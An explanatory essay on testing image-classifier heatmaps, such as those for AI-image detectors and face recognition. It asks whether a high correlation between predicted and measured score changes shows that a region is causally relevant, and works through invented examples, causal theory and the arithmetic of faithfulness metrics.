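# Does correlation between predicted and measured score changes show that an image region is causally relevant?

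## The test and the question it raises

A heatmap, or attribution map, is a picture that explains one output of an image classifier by scoring the importance of each pixel or region of the image. Software developers, auditors and forensic examiners use heatmaps to explain why a program classified a photograph as fake, or matched two photographs as the same person. Since a heatmap can misrepresent how the program works, researchers test it. They alter parts of the image, measure how much the output changes each time, and correlate those changes with the ones predicted from the heatmap. Readers may infer from a high correlation that the brightest region caused the output. An expert may report that inference to a court, so it matters whether the correlation supports it.

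### From pixels to a verdict

An image model performs a long series of arithmetic operations on the numbers that record each pixel's colour. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a standard design, the convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, sets negative responses to zero and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The last layers combine the results into one number per category, and a final step converts those numbers into probabilities. During training, the network processes labelled images, 1.3 million in this case, and an algorithm sets the filters by repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce the error. Because the filters are learned this way, there is no written rule, such as "check the eyes", to look up afterwards.

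A detector of generated images needs to output only one number. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for the photographs that customers attach to marketplace reviews, where a convincing fake can get a customer a refund. Its internals differ from the 2013 design, but its final stage is much the same. The model outputs a raw score, which is turned into a verdict by a threshold that the researchers set on a separate batch of images. The raw score works as a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that an AI system generated the photograph. Zero means even odds, and positive scores point towards "generated".

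Face recognition systems score a pair of photographs. The model turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score measures how similar the two lists are, usually as the cosine of the angle between them.

Take an invented case. A detector gives a photograph of a woman's face a score of 4.0. That corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1, or a probability of 0.98, that the photograph came from an AI system. The threshold is 0, so the verdict is "generated", with a good deal of room to spare. A lawyer then asks an expert which part of the face produced the verdict. The expert has a heatmap with bright patches over the eyes and the mouth. (The lawyer's question assumes that some one part did produce it, which may not be so.)

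### How a heatmap comes about

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the job of a heatmap narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the parts of the input. There are several ways to do this.

Gradient methods compute how fast the score would change if some quantity inside the model changed slightly. The best known is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which uses the filter responses of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map of responses by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and discards negative values.

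Occlusion is a cruder method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the model's output at every position. The heatmap's value at each position is the drop in the score when the square is there.

RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) darkens random combinations of areas in many copies of the image and records each copy's score. A pixel's value is roughly the average score of the copies in which that pixel stayed visible.

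Occlusion and RISE build their heatmaps entirely from the effects of altering the image, whereas Grad-CAM leaves the image unaltered. Two heatmaps of the same photograph can therefore differ even if neither program has a bug. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method makes assumptions, for instance about what it means for part of an image to be absent.

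The appearance of a heatmap also doesn't show whether the highlighted region is causally relevant. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven heatmap methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans. Most of the methods that explain a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant scans. But when the researchers removed the highlighted patches and tracked the model's confidence, the results differed substantially between these methods.

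### The test in four steps

1. **Divide the image into regions.** They can be squares of a grid, patches of similar colour, or named parts such as the eyes and the mouth.
2. **Read off the predicted changes.** Add up the heatmap's values inside each region. The sum is the score change that the heatmap implies for altering that region.
3. **Alter each region and record the measured changes.** Put a replacement where the region was (flat grey, say, or a blur), run the model again, and subtract the new score from the original one.
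4. **Correlate the two lists.** The result, the faithfulness correlation, lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when the measured changes rise and fall in step with the predicted ones.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, gave the test its usual definition. They reasoned that if the heatmap's numbers are right, setting some features to a baseline value should change the output in proportion to the sum of those features' numbers. They drew random subsets of a fixed size because there are far too many possible subsets to try them all, and they warned that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) applies the test to connected regions of natural images and interprets the results only as faithfulness under that protocol.

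Selvaraju and colleagues ran an older version of the test in the Grad-CAM paper, masking patches in 2,510 photographs and comparing the score changes with the heatmaps. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, against 0.168 to 0.220 for three rival methods, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model. That seems reasonable as a comparison between methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and an average over all the photographs doesn't show how any one patch affects the score in a given photograph.

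In face recognition, the measured change is a drop in similarity between two photographs. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes a procedure that blurs the face in both photographs, then blurs an equal area of background instead, and takes the difference between the two drops. If blurring the face lowers similarity more, the similarity came mainly from the face. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that similarity between photographs of different people drops sharply when a mask covers the most salient regions, typically the nose and the eyes.

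Back to the invented case. Suppose the expert runs the test on six regions, far fewer than a real test would use, with flat grey as the replacement:

| Region | Predicted change | Measured change | Score after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Mouth | 0.8 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Nose | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Cheeks | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Hair | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Background | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.9 |

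The correlation is 0.90, which most people would call high. Yet the mouth has the second-largest predicted change of the six regions, and painting it grey, the only experiment on it, did not change the score. An expert who answered "the eyes and the mouth, and a correlation of 0.90 confirms it" would therefore have no support for including the mouth. Replacing the eyes lowered the score by 2.1 points, but the resulting score of 1.9 is still above the threshold, so the detector still returns "generated" for a photograph with no eyes in it.

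### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions by the kind of information needed to answer them. Correlation belongs to the lowest level, association, where seeing one thing changes what we should expect of another. For example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.

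An intervention means changing something and recording the result. Pearl argues that a shop cannot use old sales records to determine how doubling its price would affect sales, because customers may have faced quite different conditions when the price last went up.

A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that is already over. For example, if someone took an aspirin and their headache went away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? Civil courts ask the same kind of question when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's action. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes the whole scheme as seeing, doing and imagining.

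Information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one, which is why people are taught that correlation is not causation. That warning only partly applies to the heatmap test.

Consider where the measured changes come from. The expert did not go through a pile of photographs and notice that the ones with odd eyes tended to score high. In that case the eyes might have been standing in for something that tends to accompany them, such as the lighting or the file format. The expert changed the eyes in one photograph and left every other pixel alone. The model is fixed, and the same input gives the same score each time, so the 2.1 points can only come from that change. This is an intervention, and a cleaner one than medicine usually gets. It even yields a counterfactual. Pearl points out that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients to see how they would have fared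 without the drug. A model, though, will take the same photograph twice. With grey in place of the eyes the score is 1.9, and the expert has no need to imagine it. (The grey patch has edges and an odd look of its own, so 2.1 is the effect of swapping these eyes for that patch, which may differ from the effect of losing what the eyes showed.)

The 0.90, by contrast, is the correlation between predicted score changes and those measured by experiment, so it shows how closely the predictions track the measurements. Similarly, if a pharmacologist guessed the effects of twenty drugs before their trials, and the guesses correlated with the results at 0.90, that would show the pharmacologist was good at guessing. The evidence on whether a particular drug works would still come from that drug's trial.

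Some of the literature makes this easy to miss. Petsiuk and colleagues called two related tests "causal metrics". Deletion removes pixels, starting with the most important, and tracks how fast the model's probability falls. Insertion adds them back in the same order and tracks the rise. Deletion was based on the idea that removing the cause will force the model to change its decision. *FAME* (2026) uses both tests to compare heatmaps for face recognition. Kuturin and colleagues likewise treat a heatmap as a claim about causes. They require that deleting the highlighted area change the score more than deleting an area chosen without consulting the detector, but they don't call a heatmap a faithful explanation even when it meets this requirement.

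Deletion tests bear on whether the highlighted pixels matter, at least as a group. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) classes them under "dependence", which means that disturbing the chosen features should change the score. It classes the faithfulness correlation under "correspondence", which means that the heatmap's values should track the score changes. The paper also observes that a heatmap does not itself determine how it should be read, so readers can take it as a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or a shortlist of the regions that count. The lawyer wants a shortlist, but the correlation tests the heatmap as a forecast.

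### The short answer and the order of work

The faithfulness correlation alone does not establish that a region is causally relevant. It can mislead when it is high, as the mouth example shows, and also when it is low. With a useless heatmap, the correlation falls sharply, but replacing the eyes still lowers the score by 2.1 points. The relevant evidence is the region's own measured score change, together with grounds for thinking that this change is not an artifact of the replacement used.

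Even a well-established effect on the score shows only how the detector responds to a region, not that anyone tampered with the woman's eyes. Kuturin and colleagues found that most of the near-perfect results from an early version of their detector came from differences in file format between the real and the generated photographs.

The expert first decides which claim to test, because "the eyes affected the score" and "the eyes produced the verdict" require different experiments. The expert then computes the correlation and treats it as a measure of the heatmap's quality. Next, the expert chooses what to replace the region with, since grey, blur and another person's eyes may give different results. A drop of 2.1 means little without a control, so the expert also measures how the score changes when a grey patch of the same size covers other parts of the picture. The expert then replaces regions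 together, because the zero score change for the mouth does not rule out that the eyes and the mouth carry the same evidence and the detector needs only one of them. Only after these steps should the expert consider what the results imply about the woman or the history of the file, and then write the statement for the court.

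## Stating the causal claim before testing it

A lawyer would like an expert to say that "the eyes caused the result", but that sentence can mean at least five different things, and an experiment that supports one meaning may be irrelevant to another. The invented photograph, with its score of 4.0 and threshold of 0, is enough to show how they differ.

### Five claims about one pair of eyes

| Claim | Example sentence | Observation that would refute it |
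|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "The heatmap's values track the score changes we measured." | A low correlation once the expert tests more regions |
| Region effect | "Painting the eyes grey lowers this photograph's score by 2.1." | A rerun in which the score stays at 4.0 |
| Content effect | "Something about how these eyes look raised the score." | A score of 4.0 after a seamless swap for the eyes of a genuine photograph |
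| Verdict | "Without the eyes, the detector would not have returned 'generated'." | A score still above the threshold after the replacement |
| Claim about the world | "An AI system made these eyes." | The camera's original file, with the same eyes in it |

The experiments so far settle some of these claims. The prediction claim holds, though only over six regions. The region effect is what the expert measured. The verdict claim is false, at least for a grey replacement, because 1.9 is still above the threshold. The content effect remains open because the 2.1 includes any effect of the grey patch itself. The experiments have not tested the claim about the world.

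The verdict claim also depends on the threshold, which has nothing to do with this photograph. If the developers had set it at 2.0, the same grey patch would have changed the verdict, and the eyes would have counted as a necessary region. Two experts using different thresholds could give opposite answers about the same model and photograph and both be right, so anyone who makes this claim has to state the threshold.

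The claim about the world can be true even when every claim about the eyes and the score is false. Suppose a retoucher repainted the eyes, but the detector responds only to noise in the background. Replacing the eyes would not change the score, even though they are fake.

The same distinctions apply to face recognition. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* reports that similarity drops when noses and eyes are masked, which is a region effect. "Both photographs show the same woman" is a claim about the world, and it could prove false without any score changing, for example if one photograph turned out to show her twin sister.

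Papers on deepfake detection often go from claiming that a region affects a detector's score to claiming that traces of manipulation in that region do. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, to a detector. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Both methods highlight the eyes, nose, mouth and edges of the face, where manipulation often leaves blending errors and mismatched texture. The paper takes the maps as a sign that confident predictions rest on clearer traces of manipulation, but a detector that responded to any nose, manipulated or not, could produce the same maps. LIME offers some evidence of region effects because it alters the image, but hiding a nose also hides any blending error on it, so the change in score doesn't show which of them the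 detector responded to.

*A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) extends its claim beyond the model to which regions were actually manipulated. It presents a Grad-CAM map and a map of compression residuals side by side as "cross-confirmation of manipulated regions" that investigators could use. The paper also compares its heatmaps with masks recording where the tampering took place, which is better evidence for such a claim. But those masks came with the benchmark datasets, and investigators don't have such masks in casework.

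Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, defines faithfulness as whether a heatmap identifies the regions a model actually uses, but measures it with a rank-based score computed region by region. That score shows how well the map orders the regions overall, so a map can score well and still be wrong about the one region that matters in a given case. Kuturin and colleagues are more careful. They don't call a heatmap faithful for beating a control, because that is one test with one replacement strategy, and they don't call a heatmap empty for failing to beat one.

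*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) finds the same habit in research on language models, where papers often describe associations as if they were the effects of interventions. It recommends naming the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly, before choosing a method. The estimand for the region effect is easy to name, since it is the original score minus the score with grey eyes. The claim that "the eyes caused the result" has no estimand until someone decides what it means.

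### Setting an input or observing it

Researchers dispute the word "causal" itself, and the dispute grew out of the technical question of how to compute a model's output when a feature is missing. Many attribution methods require this output, but a model can't run with a feature missing, so they have to substitute something for it. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the features. It reveals them one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, and they depend on how one computes the expected output while some features are still hidden.

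The theory behind SHAP used conditional expectations, which average the model's output over the cases in the data that share the known features' values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this is a mistake. They treat a model's inputs as variables that one can set, and its output as their effect. On this view, dropping a feature requires an interventional expectation, which sets the known inputs and averages the output over hidden inputs drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values.

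Their simplest example has two features, which here will be whether the eyes in a photograph have a telltale texture and whether the mouth has it. Half the photographs in the data have the texture in both places and half have it in neither. A toy detector takes both features as yes-or-no inputs but uses only the eyes, and its output is 1 if they have the texture and 0 if they don't. For a photograph with the texture in both places, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

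| Features known | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Eyes only | 1 | 1 |
| Mouth only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where the mouth alone is known. Every photograph with a textured mouth also has textured eyes, so the conditional expectation is 1. The interventional calculation sets the mouth input to "textured" and draws the eyes from all the photographs. Half of those photographs have textured eyes, so the interventional expectation is 1/2.

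Under conditioning, then, adding the mouth changes the expected output by 1/2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after the eyes. Its credit is the average, 1/4, and the eyes get the other 1/4. Under intervention, adding the mouth changes nothing in either order, because repainting it wouldn't change the detector's output. The mouth therefore gets 0 and the eyes get the full 1/2. So conditioning gives half the credit to a feature that the detector doesn't use.

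Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional expectations are the right way to drop a feature, but intervening may push the model out of distribution. To get the 1/2 in the third row, the calculation runs the detector on a face with a textured mouth and plain eyes, which never occurs in the data. Conditioning avoids such faces. Sarpong and Commey note that interventional and conditional expectations agree only when the features are independent, and the parts of a face are far from independent.

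In the heatmap test, the choice of replacement can follow either idea. In Sarpong and Commey's scheme, a fixed replacement such as flat grey is a limiting case of the interventional approach. An inpainting program that reconstructs the eyes from the rest of the face is closer to conditioning. In the toy example, it would fill in textured eyes to match the textured mouth. The output would stay at 1, and the eyes would appear to have no effect even though the detector uses only the eyes.

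*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared conditioning and intervention on real datasets. One model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether people in an American health survey would die within five years. Body mass index wasn't an input, but conditioning still gave it credit because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs, while intervention gave it none.

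Two further experiments suggest when each approach is useful. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default on a loan, and each applicant could reset up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one. In the second, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. They recommend intervention for explaining the model, but spreading credit over correlated features can help when the goal is to learn about the world behind the data.

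The lawyer asked what produced the detector's output, which is a question about the model. The expert should therefore answer it by altering the model's inputs, and Janzing and colleagues are right to call the result causal.

### A cause of the score or a cause of the fact

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, seem to say the opposite. They consider the same operation, changing one input while holding the others fixed and recording the change in the prediction, and call the result inherently associational. In their example, a model trained on ice cream sales and drownings will predict more drownings if someone raises the sales figure, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

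They then work out when the average of such changes over a dataset does reveal real causes. In the simplest case, a feature has a non-zero average effect exactly when it is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

- The statistical dependences in the data match the causal structure that produced the data.
- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data precisely.
- The dataset leaves out no direct cause of the outcome.
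- None of the inputs is an effect of the outcome.

Further theorems relax the condition about missing causes. The dataset may lack a direct cause if it contains a stand-in, meaning a cause or an effect of the missing one. The stand-in will then show a non-zero effect, but so will some features with no such connection. Testing whether a feature is statistically independent of the outcome removes some of these false positives but not all. The causal interpretation fails if a missing cause has no stand-in.

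Cheng and colleagues checked this on simulated data, where they knew the true causes. Agreement between the true direct causes and the features with non-zero effects was close to 100% when no causes were missing, and between 84% and 99% when the missing causes had stand-ins. It fell to between 69% and 86% when two to six missing causes had no stand-ins.

A detector of generated images fails the theorem's condition about effects. If the outcome is the image's origin, either a camera or an AI system, then the inputs are all, at best, effects of the outcome. For example, the origin determines what the eyes look like, not the other way around. Face recognition fails the same condition, because who a person is determines what their face looks like. So even a flawless detector trained on perfect data wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions.

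*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) uses small simulated systems to illustrate how a feature caused by the outcome can be an excellent predictor with high SHAP importance, even though changing it doesn't change the outcome. For example, painting over a strange-looking eye in a generated photograph doesn't make the photograph genuine. Conversely, a feature that affects the outcome only through a second feature has a real effect, but it has little predictive importance once the model includes the second. *CAS* (2026) lists other ways a feature can predict an outcome without being a cause that anyone could act on, for instance as a proxy or a confounder.

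Cheng and colleagues do, however, allow a causal reading for image classifiers. If the outcome is the label and the image is the only information available, the inputs count as causes of the label. This suits a dataset that people labelled by looking at the pictures, but it fits a detector less well. Kuturin and colleagues, for example, took their labels from records of which images they had generated, so the look of the pixels played no part in the labelling. The remaining option is to treat the model's own output, which is purely a function of the inputs, as the outcome. Janzing and colleagues do this, stating in a footnote that their outcome is the output of the system and not a property of the external world.

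The two papers don't contradict each other, because one is about what would change the score and the other is about what would change the fact the score is supposed to track. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls these "engineer-level" and "scientist-level" causality, and criticizes Janzing and colleagues for using the notation of causal inference but settling for the engineer-level version. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn about genes or diseases. But engineer-level causality is the right kind for an expert explaining a detector, as long as the expert writes "a cause of the score" in the report.

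Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give "causal relevance" an exact definition that works for either version. Set a feature to one value by intervention, then to another, and compare the two resulting distributions of the outcome. The feature's causal relevance is the largest difference that any pair of values can produce. If no pair produces a difference, the feature has causal null importance. (The definition concerns a whole population of cases. For one fixed photograph and a fixed model, each distribution shrinks to a single score.)

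The eyes in the invented photograph are relevant to the score, because the original eyes give 4.0 and grey ones give 1.9. They are null for the photograph's origin. Under this definition, one pair of values with different scores is enough to prove that a region is relevant, but proving it null requires showing that every possible pair gives the same score. Painting the mouth grey left the score at 4.0, but replacing it with somebody else's mouth might change the score. In a large network, almost any region will probably shift the score a little under some replacement, so "causally relevant" means little to a court without the size of the shift and the replacement used.

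### What happened when researchers tested their readings

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran an early check on causal explanations that people had drawn from heatmaps. They studied programs that learn to play Atari video games from the screen image by trial and error. Researchers in that field had been using heatmaps, which they called saliency maps, to explain what such programs had learned.

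A survey of 90 papers found 46 claims of this kind in 11 of them. Forty offered an explanation of the program's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly have been tested. One was that the program had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against that.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses. They used versions of the games that let them change the game's state, for instance by moving an enemy, and have the software redraw the screen.

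The first hypothesis concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Programs often open a tunnel through the wall, and the heatmap was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. The patch grew fainter when the researchers shifted the wall one way and stronger when they shifted it the other way. Shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern, so the brightness seemed to depend heavily on location.

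The other two came from Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright in the heatmap as the player's own figure, which suggested that the program used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the displayed score, randomized it, froze it, or made it count down. Each change affected how many points the program earned, often because the player's figure died early, so the display influenced play. But the heatmap looked much the same throughout. The correlation between changes in the score's brightness in the heatmap and changes in points earned was between 0.04 and 0.27.

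Over 1,000 frames, the brightness of enemies had no consistent relationship with their distance, although they had also seemed to get brighter as they came closer, as if the program had learned to respond to nearby danger. Moving the enemies nearer or further away produced correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

The heatmap did not support the story in any of the three cases. These results don't give a failure rate for heatmaps in general, because the researchers chose the hypotheses themselves and tested one type of program on two games. The Breakout experiment undermines the inference from the map, but the program may still have aimed at tunnels, since the experiment measured where the map was bright and not where the ball went. The displayed score in Amidar is the most useful case for a forensic reader because it had a real effect on play, yet the heatmap gave almost no indication of how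 play would change when the display did.

When the researchers moved an enemy, the program received an ordinary game screen. Someone examining photographs cannot make a comparable change, because nobody can photograph the woman again with different eyes. Covering her eyes with a grey patch is what the researchers call a distortion, a change to the pixels with no matching change in the scene. This is why the content effect is much harder to establish than the region effect.

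Later work on games includes more experiments of this sort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) presents more than 224 variations on over 33 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals, to expose programs that rely on shortcuts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes heatmaps in this field as mainly exploratory tools.

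### One photograph or the detector in general

In the Breakout story, a bright patch in a single frame led to a claim about what the program had learned. An expert may be tempted to make the same jump with photographs, from "grey eyes lower this photograph's score by 2.1" to "this detector relies on the eyes", which is a claim about thousands of images that the expert may never have run through it.

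According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention on one input shows what that change does to that input. Extending the result to other inputs requires a model of how the system works. An effect averaged over a set of inputs holds for the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism or that the effect will persist on new kinds of input.

Averages can mislead in the other direction too. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the output is the product of two independent features, and the second averages zero. Changing the first feature has no effect on average, although it changes the output in nearly every individual case. Similarly, if grey eyes lowered a detector's score by 2 in half of all photographs and raised it by 2 in the other half, someone who studied only average effects would conclude that the eyes don't matter. The lawyer's photograph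 would be in one of those halves, and we would have to test that photograph to find out which.

Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish three strengths of irrelevance for a prediction function. A feature can be irrelevant everywhere, irrelevant in the neighbourhood of one input, or irrelevant only in the sense that the gradient at that input is zero. For a smooth function, each implies the next, but not the reverse. On a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the gradient maps for the most confidently classified images of the digit 0 were close to zero because the output had levelled off. Integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, still gave clear values for the same images. A region in the gradient map of a very confident classification may therefore be dark only because the whole map is dark.

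The question in the invented case is about one photograph, so evidence about that photograph comes first, and it takes little work to get. A general claim needs a sample of photographs like the disputed one, and it applies to only one version of the software. Kuturin and colleagues compared heatmaps on two versions of their detector. On the earlier version, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no heatmap did better than a random one. On the version they finally selected, twelve of the seventeen heatmaps beat a random one on edited photographs, and eight did on fully generated ones.

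## Computing the correlation and reading it

A faithfulness correlation, like a region effect, describes one photograph and one version of a detector. But it summarizes many region effects in a single number, which loses much of the information in them. The formula shows exactly what is lost.

### The formula

Bhatt and colleagues define the correlation for a model f, an input x and a heatmap that gives each feature i a value φᵢ. The tester fixes a number n and draws n features at random. Each such subset S yields a predicted change p and a measured change m, and the tester computes Pearson's r over many subsets:

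p = Σ φᵢ, over the features i in S

m = f(x) − f(x with S at baseline)

r = Σ (p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[ Σ (p − p̄)² × Σ (m − m̄)² ]

In the last line, the sums run over all the subsets drawn, and p̄ and m̄ are the averages of p and m. Keeping n fixed matters because larger subsets tend to have both larger predicted changes and larger measured changes, which can raise r even for a poor heatmap.

*H-Sets* (2026), which uses the metric to rank explanation methods for image classifiers, averages the heatmap's values over S instead of summing them. With n fixed, this doesn't change r, because every sum is divided by the same number. The paper also averages r over repeated runs and test images, so its reported values compare methods rather than single heatmaps.

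The choice of feature matters more. If every pixel is a feature, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, argue that removing scattered pixels may be somewhat meaningless, since the pixels around each gap still carry most of the lost information. They remove square patches instead. Another reason to use regions, given in *NObSP* (2026), is that maps of the Grad-CAM type are too coarse for a pixel-level test. An expert asked about eyes or a mouth would want to test whole regions anyway.

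The baseline is what the expert puts where the region was, and r can change with it.

### Eight regions and one wrong answer

The second invented example is a photograph of a man, which the same detector also classifies as generated. The expert divides it into eight regions and paints them grey one at a time, so n is 1. The last column gives each region's contribution to the numerator of the formula, (p − p̄)(m − m̄).

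| Region | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Left eye | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| Nose | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Right eye | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Chin | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Forehead | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Background | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Hairline | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.02 |

The contributions add up to 1.094, and the two sums of squares are 1.119 and 1.249. So r is 1.094 / √(1.119 × 1.249), or about 0.93.

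The hairline is a similar case to the mouth in the woman's photograph. It ranks third in the heatmap, and its predicted score drop is twice the nose's, but painting it grey does not change the score.

The last column shows how r can stay so high. The mouth and the left eye together contribute about three quarters of the total. The hairline's predicted drop of 0.4 happens to be close to the average of 0.34, so its contribution is close to zero however badly the prediction fails. Leaving the hairline out raises r to 0.98, so a complete miss on the third-ranked region lowers r by less than 0.06.

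Testing regions in groups wouldn't necessarily expose the error. If the regions' effects simply add up, r over all 28 pairs, or all 56 groups of three, is exactly the same 0.93, because grouping multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor. (When the effects don't add up, r can differ.)

### Two other ways to mark the same heatmap

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. For the eight regions it is 0.63, well below 0.93, mainly because the hairline falls from third place to joint last. However, ranking can exaggerate small errors. The forehead and the chin each differ from their predictions by only 0.1, which may not matter in practice, but both change rank and lower the correlation.

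Infidelity, the measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced, is an average squared error:

infidelity = average of (p − m)²

A perfect heatmap has an infidelity of zero. Here the squared errors add up to 0.20, for an average of 0.025, and the hairline accounts for 0.16 of the 0.20. An expert who listed the errors region by region would find the bad prediction at once. (This simple version assumes that the heatmap's values are already in units of the score. The full definition multiplies each value by the amount by which the pixel changes, so that it also works for gradients, which are rates.)

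Many heatmaps, including Grad-CAM's, have no natural units, and it seems unfair to penalize them for that. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* therefore multiplies each heatmap by the best-fitting factor before computing infidelity. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) rewrites infidelity as a correlation. Both changes make methods easier to compare, but they also remove some or all of the penalty for getting the size of an effect wrong. Readers therefore need to check which version of infidelity a report uses.

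### What can change while r stays the same

Suppose the heatmap for the man's photograph stays as it is and the experiment comes out differently.

| Measured drops | Pearson's r | Spearman | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.025 |
| Each divided by 100 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.249 |
| 0.3 subtracted from each | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.145 |
| 1.2 subtracted from each | 0.93 | 0.63 | 1.585 |
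| All equal to 0.5 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.166 |

Dividing every measured drop by 100 leaves r at 0.93, because it shrinks the top and the bottom of the formula equally. In the original experiment, painting the mouth grey lowers the log-odds by 1.1, so the odds that the photograph is generated fall to a third of their original value. After the division, the log-odds fall by 0.011 and the odds by about 1%. It would be hard to tell a court that the mouth mattered in the second case.

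Subtracting a constant from every m doesn't change r either, because it lowers the average m̄ by the same amount. If 0.3 is subtracted, painting any of six regions grey raises the score, and if 1.2 is subtracted, this is true of all eight. The heatmap then has the wrong sign for every region where it predicted a drop, but r is still 0.93. Something like this could happen in practice if the detector treated any flat grey patch as a sign of a generated image, because every altered copy's score would then rise by about the same amount.

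In the last row every region matters equally, so each m equals the average, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and there is no correlation to report. Shanklin and colleagues therefore require some variance in both lists before they apply it. Drops that are nearly equal may be worse in practice, because the software still returns a number. If all eight drops lay between 0.49 and 0.51, r would depend entirely on those tiny differences and could be strongly positive or strongly negative. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates heatmaps for classifiers of satellite and aerial images, reports the same weakness in a closely related metric. Its numerator and denominator can both approach zero, which makes the result undefined or misleading even if the explanation is faithful.

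The correlation r can be high even when a given region has no effect on the score, and it can be low even when every region has a large effect. The hairline's own row shows whether the hairline affects the score.

### When a high correlation is evidence

People who rely on the correlation can reasonably reply that nobody can test every region with every replacement, and that a heatmap that has correctly predicted many score changes deserves some trust about the next one.

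Suppose the expert has not tested the man's left ear, and the heatmap gives it a predicted drop of 1.0. A straight line fitted to the eight regions forecasts a measured drop of 0.94, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.41 to 1.46. That is decent evidence that painting the ear grey would lower the score. If the heatmap had given the ear 0.4, though, the interval would run from −0.10 to 0.80, which includes zero. The same r of 0.93 therefore supports a conclusion about an ear with a very bright patch and leaves the question open for an ear with a moderately bright one. (These intervals assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, and that the ear is like the other regions. Eight regions are too few to check this.)

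Running the detector again with the ear greyed out would answer the question directly. Forecasts are more useful when there are too many cases to test, such as when a developer has thousands of photographs or wants to compare several heatmap methods. They can also help an expert decide which regions to test first.

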